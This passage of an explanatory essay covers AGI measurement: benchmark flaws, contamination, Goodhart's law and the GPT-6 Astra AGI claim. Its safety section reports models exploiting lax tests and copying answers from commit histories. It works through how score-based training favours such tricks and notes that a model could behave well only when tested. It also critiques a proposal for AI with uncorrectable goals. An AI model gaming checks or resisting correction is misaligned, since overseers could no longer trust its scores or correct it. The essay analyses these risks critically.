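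The largest doubt is whether the measured time horizons apply to other kinds of work. METR's earlier *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to activities such as self-driving and using a computer. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A single time horizon for AI would require a weight for each kind of work, which the charter's word "most" doesn't specify.

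Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the case with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. He puts the extrapolated horizon of the best models in September at 26.7 hours at 80% success. This is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compares estimates for the same models, the gap shrinks to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

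Naam derives the 26.7 hours from a different index of capabilities, so it isn't a METR measurement, and a company's real tasks may include some that nobody could have completed. But these problems would have to account for a very large gap, and METR's own finding that agents do worse on messier tasks is consistent with that gap. A small trial on a particular job is better evidence for deciding whether to give that job to an AI than a time horizon of any length.

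### A test with a human judge

The designers of all these tests choose the tasks in advance, which is a weakness. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes the Turing-AGI Test, which leaves that choice to a judge. An AI or a skilled professional gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software, such as a browser and Zoom. The judge designs several days of work and doesn't reveal it beforehand. For example, the candidate might train as a call-centre operator, then take calls and receive feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

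Ng's test has advantages over a fixed benchmark. Developers can't tune a model for tasks that nobody has chosen yet. The training period also shows whether a system can learn on the job, and would probably reveal if it forgot what it had learned the day before. Unlike Turing's original test, Ng's gives no credit for seeming human. Ng recalls that imitating typing errors helped programs fool the judges in the Loebner Prize, a contest based on Turing's test.

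The drawback is that two judges may disagree. If one chooses data entry and another chooses a week of negotiating with suppliers, the same system could pass the first test and fail the second. The measure therefore lacks the objectivity that the argument's second premise requires. Judges who know that the candidate is an AI may also be stricter or more lenient with it. A competition could reduce this bias by having them grade the finished work without knowing who did it.

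Using more judges would reduce the role of chance. If a system can do half of all remote jobs, and each judge picks one at random, it has a 50% chance of passing with one judge but about a 3% chance of passing with all five if there are five. A system that can do 90% of the jobs would still fail with at least one of five judges about 41% of the time, so an organiser has to decide whether one failure means failing the whole test. Ng doesn't specify the number of judges or the pass mark.

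Several days of work for each judge and each human professional would also be expensive, and the results would be hard to repeat, because a task is no longer a surprise once a judge has used it. The test is therefore poorly suited to engineers who want to compare versions of a model every day, and better suited to checking an announcement that AGI has arrived, which is the use Ng has in mind. He writes that it would be "a good thing" if every system fell short, because that would reduce the hype.

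### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

OpenAI and Microsoft had to make a work-based definition of AGI usable in a contract. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once AGI arrived. This gave OpenAI a financial reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it for as long as possible. Under the charter's definition, their lawyers could have argued at length over whether AGI had arrived.

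The 2023 agreement replaced that argument with a reported profit threshold of $100 billion. According to documents that The Information described in December 2024, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate that amount, which was roughly the maximum total profit to which its earliest investors were entitled. Because the systems only had to be able to generate the profits, the two companies could still have disagreed about forecasts until the profits were earned.

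Profit is also a strange proxy for general ability. A narrow system could make $100 billion by selling advertising, even if it couldn't do most kinds of work. A true AGI might never make that much if competitors offered something equally good at cost. The threshold makes more sense as a way to protect investors, by ensuring their returns before OpenAI was free to take its technology elsewhere.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first, so they would expire even if the experts never agreed. The panel took the decision away from OpenAI, which had the most to gain by declaring AGI, but the public announcement didn't say who would sit on the panel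 or what evidence would persuade them.

A joint statement on 27 February 2026 said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been reached were unchanged. On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced new terms. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

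The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder and heise online's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership* reported that it was gone. OpenAI also published new principles that month, which put less weight on AGI than the charter had, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

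OpenAI and Microsoft had tried a profit threshold and a panel of experts before they settled on calendar dates. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September, no payment to Microsoft still depended, under the published terms, on whether the model was AGI.

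## What happens when the measure becomes the target

OpenAI had a financial interest in how people defined AGI while its contract with Microsoft had an AGI clause. Developers have a similar interest in benchmarks, because high scores attract customers and investors. The economist Charles Goodhart described the danger in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, observing that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once people use it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark into today's Goodhart's law, about measures that become targets, and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. Hackett, in *The biggest mistake in AI research*, gives the example of hospitals rewarded for shortening patients' stays. They start sending people home too early, so the figures improve while care gets worse.

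*Goodhart Taxonomy*, by the researcher Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes four ways things can go wrong when a measure becomes the target. They differ in how much damage they do and in whether anyone can correct for it.

### How scores and ability come apart

Every score is partly luck, since a system may happen to get questions that suit it. Let A be a system's ability and E the error in its score, both measured from the average, so that its score is A + E. If A and E follow bell curves and are unrelated, the average ability of systems that score s is

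s × var(A) / (var(A) + var(E))

where var is the variance, a measure of how widely something varies. If ability and error have equal variance, the fraction is one half. A system that scores 30 points above average is then, on average, only 15 points above average in ability. The other 15 points are luck, and it will probably lose them on a new test. If error has three times the variance of ability, as it might on a short test, the expected ability is only 7.5 points above average.

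This can happen without anyone cheating. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that chooses its players by height alone. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best. This is the easiest form of Goodhart's law to deal with, because the formula gives the correction. The ranking is also still useful, since a system that scores 30 points above average is probably better than one that scores 20 points above.

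The damage is worse when selection reaches extremes where the usual pattern no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, for example, needed leg braces to walk. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the likelihood of very large gaps between the measure and the goal. If such gaps are common enough, pushing the measure higher can be useless or even harmful.

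For example, a developer might test 10,000 programs whose abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The test measures ability perfectly, except that ten programs of average ability trigger a bug that adds 200 points to their scores. Keeping the top 1,000 programs gives the developer a group about 17 points above average in ability, but keeping only the top ten gives the ten with the bug, which are no better than average. If whatever triggers the bug also makes a program worse at its job, keeping the top ten gives worse programs than choosing at random.

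A measure may also track the goal only because both depend on something else. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes an automatic judge that scores long answers higher because good answers tend to be long, perhaps since informative answers are. If developers train a model to score well with this judge, the model's answers get longer but no better.

Finally, a developer may deliberately exploit the measure by training a model on the test questions, or a model may do so by finding a way to score well without doing the task. The 2022 paper states that its experiments were unlikely to show models doing this, because the models were too weak for such strategies. It warns that its results might no longer apply once models are capable enough.

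### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

Several of these problems affected SWE-bench Verified, a leading test of coding ability from August 2024. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests then check whether the problem is gone and everything else still works. OpenAI created the benchmark from an older one by having engineers review 1,699 tasks, three per task, and keeping 500.

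In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* gave two reasons for abandoning the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress. It examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one case, a correct solution failed unless it included a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. Other tests checked for work that the description didn't request, such as fixes to three problems when it covered only one.

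Eighty-two tasks (59.4% of 138) make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that met every requirement in the descriptions but couldn't guess the unstated ones would therefore find it hard to score much above 84%, and the best models were already close to that.

OpenAI's second reason was that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the task description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about the tasks, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task descriptions. Google's model did this for one task when given only the task's identification number.

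The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since a leaked test can make rivals look better than they are. That motive is a reason to check OpenAI's findings, but OpenAI's evidence also counts against its own model, and readers can inspect the examples.

The benchmark had other limitations. Brand and Denain, of Epoch AI, note that it consists mainly of simple bug fixes in well-known projects. Its scores also depended on the harness, the software surrounding the model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that models did significantly better after Epoch AI upgraded this software and changed the limits on how much text the models could use. Comparing scores from before and after that change would have shown progress that didn't come from the models.

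OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, so a model that scores 80.3% must be passing some broken tasks, whether by luck, from memory or because some tests accept incomplete fixes.

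A separate audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Some tasks required a model to choose exactly the same names as the original programmer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark. The company had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes, instead of solving the tasks.

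### Overfitting to puzzles nobody has seen

Keeping test questions secret stops a model from memorising the answers, which is why ARC Prize keeps its official test puzzles private, but the model can still become familiar with the type of question. *ARC Prize 2025* reports a new kind of overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, but here a model that has trained on a lot of public material about the puzzles does well on the private puzzles because they are so similar to the public ones.

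The written reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think strongly suggests that its training included ARC data. The model received each puzzle as a grid of numbers, and its instructions mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. But it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours those numbers have in ARC's puzzles. ARC Prize could not determine whether the data was included intentionally or how much it had raised the scores.

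Hackett argues that the 2025 contest winner was probably less intelligent than the 2024 winner under Chollet's definition, which measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns. The ARChitects, who won in 2024, trained their system on many artificial puzzles and then on variations of each test puzzle. The 2025 winners, an Nvidia team called NVARC, used a similar system with more and better artificial data. The comparison is not conclusive, because the 2025 contest used a different and much harder version of the test. But both teams put their effort into preparing for the type of puzzle, which is what the contest rewarded.

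### More code, but not much more software

A measure can also become misleading without anyone gaming it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active ones from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as one types, to agents that carry out a whole task alone. The more closely a measure was tied to finished software, the less it rose:

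| Measure | Level with AI tools, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

AI raised coding activity, measured in commits, by up to 180%, but releases by only 30%. The 30% figure excludes the most independent agents. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate how these agents, which cannot publish software themselves, affected releases. Without them, the increase in commits is still 140%.

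Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do. If a release takes four days of coding and six of reviewing, testing and launching, coding 2.4 times as fast reduces the total from 10 days to about 7.7, which allows 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time, the increase would be only 67%.

The study also covered four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had grown, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data can't show which. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use.

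This shows how far a convenient measure can be from what people want even before anyone aims at it. It isn't quite an example of Goodhart's law, because the developers need not have been aiming for more commits. A firm that judged its AI tools by lines of code would think they had multiplied its output by 17. If it then paid its programmers by the line, the measure would become even less useful.

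### What the remedies cost

Keeping tasks secret is the most obvious remedy. OpenAI now wants experts to write new tasks privately and trained reviewers to grade the results, an approach it calls "resource-intensive". Checking existing tasks also takes a lot of work. OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks required at least 828 expert reviews. For tasks that are already public, it suggests password protection and canary strings (distinctive pieces of text that let developers find test material and remove it from their training data), though these work only if developers use them.

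Secrecy also limits which models can be tested. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 puzzles that ARC Prize has never released and another 120 that it uses to test commercial models. The second set carries some risk of leaking, because ARC Prize has to send the puzzles to the developers' computers. The first set is safer, but using it to test a model that runs only on its developer's computers would expose it to the same risk.

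Replacing old tasks with new ones would help with overfitting. ARC Prize considers this a permanent job, in which designers study each generation of AI and adapt the benchmark every year. But scores from different versions may not be comparable. This matters most to forecasters who estimate when AGI will arrive by extending a trend in scores, since they need every score to be on the same scale.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence for frontier AI forecasts up to 12 August 2026, covering 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions. One check compared seven systems that METR had measured on both the old and new versions of its time-horizon test. Each doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so a system whose horizon was 16 times another's on the old version would have one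 about 28 times as long on the new version. A forecaster who joined the two sets of results could mistake part of this difference for faster progress.

With only seven systems, the 2.3 could plausibly be anywhere from 2.0 to 2.6. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a simple shift between two versions of a test would take roughly 23 to 31 systems measured on both. Anyone who replaces a benchmark and wants to preserve the trend would therefore have to retest many old models.

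Costa also found that the evidence is patchy. Only seven of the 62 systems have both an estimate of the computing power used to train them and a METR time horizon, so there is little basis for predicting one from the other. No compute estimate exists for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those from 2026. None of the 35 systems whose weights anyone can download has a METR horizon. METR is also the source of 52 of the 71 main quantitative results. A fault in its tasks or methods could affect all 52, so they are not independent confirmations.

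Costa originally chose the systems and records to relate computing power to capability, which partly explains this concentration. The audit therefore doesn't show that 73.2% of all AI measurements come from METR. Its main conclusion, that a forecast that gives a date depends on a particular version of a particular test, still holds. Costa doesn't think forecasting is impossible, and recommends using many kinds of measurement instead of looking for one perfect score.

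Checking real outcomes avoids some of these difficulties, but it takes longer and leaves more room for other explanations. Demirer and colleagues needed Microsoft's internal data to find out when developers started using each tool, and they still couldn't tell why people weren't using the new apps. Outcomes can become targets too. If a firm rewards programmers for the number of releases, they can split one release into three.

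Another remedy is to change how researchers respond to a score. *Tests make creating AI hard*, an online essay, distinguishes a measure, which helps researchers correct their theory of intelligence, from a test, which they just try to pass. If a chatbot does well with judges but nobody can teach it to add two numbers, researchers should conclude that their theory left out something about learning, not just give the chatbot more prepared replies. Readers of the essay doubted that this avoids Goodhart's law, because researchers would still choose the theories that led to better results. The objection is fair, but a researcher who has to explain why a score went up is at least more likely to notice when the cause was a fault in the test.

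### What a score leaves out about safety

A performance measure is based only on results, so it gives no information about what a system is trying to do. One assistant might be trying to help its users and another to please whoever grades it. They would get the same score as long as the grader could see and correctly judge everything they did. They would behave differently when the grader made a mistake or wasn't there.

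Training on scores can favour the second kind of system. Suppose a model can either attempt a difficult programming task honestly, which passes the tests 30% of the time, or use a trick that passes them 90% of the time without solving the problem. If it starts by using each method half the time, three-quarters of its successes come from the trick. If each round of training then makes it use each method in proportion to that method's share of the successes, it will use the trick 75% of the time after one round, 90% after two and 96% after three. Over those three rounds its score rises from 60% to about 88%, even though nobody has asked it to cheat.

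OpenAI's human reviewers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, was that the tests were too lax. Training a model on tasks like these would reward it for unfinished work.

There is also direct evidence that current models exploit faults in their tests, which researchers could still treat as a future problem in 2022. Some models copied answers from the commit histories in SWE-Bench Pro, and METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted attempts that exploited bugs or used forbidden methods.

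These cases don't prove that a model intends to deceive anyone. A human programmer who found the answer in a project's history might reasonably use it, unless the instructions said not to. But a high score can't show whether a model would obey such an instruction or work around it. Costa's list of useful measurements includes tests of propensity, which record what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. These tests are also measures, so Goodhart's law applies to them too, and a model could learn to behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested.

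Tests that understate a model's ability are also dangerous. OpenAI uses coding evaluations to help decide whether a model is safe to release. If such tests reject correct solutions, a company could underestimate the harm people could do with the model.

### Whether AGI should be the target

If aiming at a measure can spoil it, aiming at AGI might spoil AI research in a similar way. This is roughly what Borhane Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors argue in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research*, which appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025. They describe six "traps" that make it harder to choose good goals, and think that talk of AGI makes each one worse:

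- Illusion of consensus: people use the same word and assume they agree on the goal.
- Supercharging bad science: vague concepts lead to claims that nobody can properly test, such as the claim that a model has "imagination".
- Presuming value-neutrality: researchers treat a decision about which abilities are desirable as if it were purely technical.
- Goal lottery: money, fashion or luck determines which goals people pursue, as when researchers chase top benchmark scores for the prestige.
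- Generality debt: developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for, and have more work to do later.
- Normalized exclusion: the people whom AI affects, and experts from other fields, have little say in its goals.

This is why the paper calls for many specific goals and for more people to help choose them. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, co-author Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face gives the example of assistive technology, which is meant to help people with particular needs. She thinks the pursuit of AGI draws attention away from the careful analysis this requires.

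The paper argues that the field needs more than a better definition of AGI, though it accepts that some researchers have defined the term carefully enough to avoid some of the traps. Its first reason is that people usually want AGI as a goal because it unifies the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. Its second is that the term has so much cultural significance that even a careful definition would feed the hype. If the field must have one overall goal, the paper suggests supporting and benefiting human beings.

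The claim that AGI makes the traps worse is the weakest part of the case. Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that the scientific problems the paper describes all exist independently of AGI. Showing that AGI makes them worse would require comparing research that aims at AGI with similar research that doesn't, and the paper doesn't do this. Its proposed alternative is also vague, because people disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about AGI.

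Some critics of AGI benchmarks say that a bad operational definition is worse than none. If psychologists defined happiness as the number of times a person smiles each day, they would understand it less well than before. For example, they would count a shop assistant as very happy just because her employer required her to smile.

Whether a bad definition does harm depends on how people use it. A researcher who treats smiles as one clue among several can learn from them and drop them after meeting the shop assistant. The first thermometers were poor too, but scientists improved them because they didn't treat the readings as the definition of temperature. The critics are right about definitions that people can't easily revise, such as one in a contract or one a company has promised its investors it will meet.

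Hackett thinks nobody can build intelligence by aiming at it, so he doesn't expect a better benchmark to help. He distinguishes a target, the property one cares about, from a probe, something measurable that usually goes with it. IQ tests work as probes because people don't normally grow up preparing for them. Once engineers build systems to pass such a test, the result no longer indicates anything broader.

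Hackett sees no way for a benchmark designer to escape this. Developers who can guess what is in the test can prepare for it without building anything intelligent, while those who can't guess have no problem to work on. He concludes that AGI, if it is possible at all, cannot be the solution to an explicitly stated problem.

Hackett also objects to training systems with rewards, which he compares to breeding animals. A breeder who selects pigs for fatness replaces the animals' goals with his own, and nobody would call the fattest pig the cleverest. In nature, an intelligent creature changes its behavior to protect goals it already has. So he thinks developers would have to start programs running and then stop directing them, allowing them to develop their own goals. He ultimately sees no difference between artificial intelligence and artificial life.

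The dilemma about benchmarks is less strict than Hackett suggests. Teachers often tell pupils which subjects an exam will cover without revealing the questions. Some pupils do well by memorising past papers, but others learn the subject, and a varied exam can often tell them apart. His argument about rewards is too broad, because it would also apply to children, who learn from praise, marks and criticism without losing their intelligence. He could answer that children start with goals of their own, but he would then be requiring something that no performance measure tests. A machine could do every job and learn every game without satisfying him, so its achievements could never count against his view.

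His proposal would also be dangerous if it worked, because a system with goals independent of human feedback would be very hard to correct. The subtitle of his essay refers to "giving up the dream of intelligence we can control". Someone who accepted his account of intelligence might reasonably decide to build only systems that people can control.

The main argument for a common target is that it coordinates people's work. In 2025, 1,455 teams entered the ARC Prize contest, and the number of papers submitted rose from 47 to 90. The winners had to publish their methods so others could build on them. Four leading AI companies also reported their models' scores on the same puzzles, which allowed direct comparisons. Opponents of AGI as a goal are wary of this example because they think ARC has become another benchmark on which people chase top scores. But they accept that agreeing on a single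 goal can be crucial in some cases, such as responding to climate change.

However, the teams were working on grid puzzles with a fixed format and a clear score, which is a much more specific goal than AGI. The prospect of AGI may have attracted them, but the puzzles made their work comparable. This example therefore supports shared benchmarks more than it supports AGI as the goal of a whole field.

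Specific goals also need measures, and Goodhart's law applies to those measures. Fixing bugs in 12 Python projects is a very specific goal, but SWE-bench Verified, which measures it, still failed within two years. Having many goals offers more protection than making each one specific. If a developer trains a model for one test, its score on that test will rise while its other scores stay the same, and an observer can see that something is wrong. This works only if the tests are different enough that the same trick doesn't raise every score.

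## Judging a claim that AGI has been reached

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Information Age reports that he predicted people will one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and said "it might be about this model".

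He was vaguer before the announcement, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and thought that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

Three days after the release, Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He had said much the same to Lex Fridman in March. Between those two statements, TechSpot reports, he told investors that the milestone was senseless and that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks.

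AGI Society points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Nobody can check such a claim as it stands, but one can turn it into a claim that people can check:

1. Fix the definition before looking at the results.
2. Say which system the claim covers: a model, a model with its harness, or several models.
3. List the abilities that the definition requires, and mark the ones that somebody has tested.
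4. Check how reliably the system succeeds, and which people the testers compared it with.
5. Name who decides, and what they stand to gain.

### Fixing the definition

Reporters disagreed about which definition of AGI Brockman had in mind. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, linked the launch to the definition in OpenAI's charter, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) describes Brockman as using another definition OpenAI has published, systems generally smarter than humans.

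The two definitions can give different verdicts. A system might outperform people at most paid work because it is fast and never tires, without being smarter than they are. A system that is smarter than everyone might still fall short of "most" work if much of that work is manual. The second definition is also vaguer. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age which humans it refers to, what the system has to be smarter at, and with which tools.

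*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, June 2026) examines how much depends on this choice. It presents DAF-AGI, a framework for deciding whether a definition is fit to settle public claims. The framework has five scored criteria and an audit of who controls the definition. It requires that every definition go through the same procedure and that hidden choices, such as the ones Johnson asked about, be made explicit.

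Aguilera Briones groups definitions by what they count as an achievement, and then tries them on one claim: that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. These are the verdicts:

| What the definition counts | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Place on a scale of capability | No |
| Profile of mental abilities | No |
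| Efficiency at learning new skills | No |
| Replacement of human labour | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Nothing, because the term is too poor to use | Refuses to answer yes or no |

Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, and says that other people still need to apply the framework to see whether they get the same results. The evidence is also out of date. In 2024 and 2025, when it was collected, the best contest entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24%, whereas GPT-6 scores 95%, so the "no" for learning efficiency would need to be reassessed. Even with newer evidence, the definitions would still measure different things, and a system could change one answer in the table without changing the others.

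Sceptics also have to fix their definition in advance. Gary Marcus replied to Huang within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that Marcus had helped to write *A Definition of AGI* and then moved the debate to ten tasks from a bet, some of which look more like tests of superintelligence. The objection is partly unfair. Marcus and Miles Brundage made the bet at the end of 2024, before the paper and long before Astra, so he didn't invent a harder test after seeing the results. But a critic who has endorsed two standards should say which one he is using, because otherwise he can always choose the one that the latest model fails.

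### Which system the claim covers

"Astra" can refer to quite different systems. ARC Prize ran the model on its ARC-AGI-3 games with two harnesses and six levels of reasoning effort, and the scores ranged from 17.5% to 99.9%. With one harness, an adapter that keeps the model's earlier reasoning, the effort setting hardly changes the score. With the standard harness it changes the score a great deal, and more effort doesn't always help. Astra scored 17.5% at low effort, about half its score with no reasoning effort.

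A third harness, PRO-LONG, let Astra write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, and notes that the people it tested had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

A claim may be about any of these systems, as long as it is about the same one throughout. The product that customers use, which includes OpenAI's software for managing memory, is a reasonable choice. A judge should reject a claim that combines game results from one harness, office work from another and mathematics from a different model. The date of a figure also matters, because Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch.

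OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem within days of the AGI claims in September 2026, which created a real risk of crediting one system with what several had shown. AGI Society warns against this mistake. The proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra, and according to AGI Society, Astra translated the result into formal language and verified it. The proof is excellent evidence of what OpenAI can build, but Astra's own contribution was the formal checking, and that is the evidence about Astra.

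Someone could instead claim that OpenAI's models together are an AGI. That claim is legitimate, but it changes the human side of the comparison from a person to something like a research institute, because each model is used for what it does best. Few people would be surprised that an institute can do more than any of its members.

### Which abilities somebody has tested

AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades, after noting that no test of AGI is generally accepted. OpenAI had reported these results among others:

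- 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, which consists of research-level mathematics problems
- 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer
- 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam
- 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has tasks for a model working through text commands
- 41.4% on AutomationBench

The comparison has no result from Astra for some of the older tests. It lists "Prior GPT evidence" for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by producing something that its designers can't explain from its design. Astra is probably at least as good at conversation as its predecessors, but this inference could be wrong, because a developer can make a model worse at one thing while improving it at another. Other proposed tests require a robot that can make coffee or attend university. AGI Society says that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the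 proposed dimensions of intelligence.

The comparison includes the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks, of which a system has to complete eight. *On Progress Toward AGI* quotes Marcus as saying in early September that he knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of them. Astra has come close to completing two. One is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours. Astra learned the ARC games quickly, but they are far simpler than most video games. The other is to turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. Astra did this for Navier–Stokes, but the task requires it for arbitrary proofs.

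Forrester's complaint about superintelligence is partly justified here. Three of the ten tasks require work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. A system may fail only two tasks, so it must complete at least one of these three, and hardly any human has achieved anything comparable. Passing would be strong evidence of generality, but most people would fail, so a system's failure would be weak evidence about whether it matches an ordinary person.

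This is how Astra fares under the main kinds of measure:

| Measure | What it would take to count as AGI | Astra's result |
|---|---|---|
| Ability profile: *A Definition of AGI* | The abilities of a well-educated adult in all ten domains | Unknown |
| Ability profile: Burnell and colleagues | No official pass mark, though a system below the human median on any of ten faculties has a significant weakness | Unknown |
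| Learning: ARC-AGI-3 | No pass mark for AGI | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| Learning: ARC Prize's definition of AGI | Acquiring any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human | Unknown beyond puzzles and games |
| Work: Agents' Last Exam | No pass mark for AGI | 59.3% (OpenAI, September); 42.6% of public tasks (November) |
| Work: GDPval | No pass mark for AGI | Unknown |
| Work: OpenAI's charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Unknown |
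| Mixed: Marcus–Brundage tasks | At least eight of ten | Unknown |

No measure has both a score for Astra and a pass mark for AGI, which is why people could look at the same launch and reach opposite conclusions without getting any fact wrong. The two figures for Agents' Last Exam may differ because of the version, the harness or the use of partial credit, so they don't show that the model got worse.

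A single failure could settle some of these rows, though an unknown result doesn't count as one. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. If Astra did too, it would fall short of the definition in *A Definition of AGI*, however well it did at mathematics. Even then, its defenders might dispute the test. Brockman told Stratechery that he cares whether a system can learn from its user and adapt, and that he regards the way it remembers as a detail. He said that writing notes in a scratchpad has gone "unreasonably far". *A Definition of AGI* treats some workarounds of this kind as ways of hiding a gap in a system's abilities. A judge therefore has to decide before the test whether notes count as memory.

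Astra's best result was on ARC-AGI-3. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, before any model had scored highly on it, the organisation said that saturating it would not be "proof of achieving AGI", so this was not a case of raising the bar for Astra. Later scores support the caution. By the middle of November, ARC Prize listed scores above 97% for models from three companies. If a nearly perfect score were proof, all three would have built AGI. But two of these models had fallen short of what Epoch AI expects of an employee, and Epoch's trial is closer to the charter's definition than any game is.

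### Reliability and the human comparison

At the launch, OpenAI showed a video of Astra formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game while it looked for food and booked a tennis court. Fried cautions that it was not yet known whether Astra could do such work in the real world without critical errors. Even many demonstrations can't settle this. If Astra booked 20 tennis courts in 20 attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level, which may be acceptable for booking courts but too high for formatting legal contracts.

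The number of attempts allowed can determine whether a system passes. Suppose a system has a 30% chance of completing each Marcus–Brundage task on a given try. With one try per task, its chance of completing at least eight of the ten, and so passing, is about 0.2%. With five tries per task, counting the best, the same system has an 83% chance of completing any one task and about a 77% chance of passing the whole test. Several tries are fair if somebody can easily recognise the good one, as with a proof that a computer checks. They are much less fair for a legal brief, because a person has to read all five.

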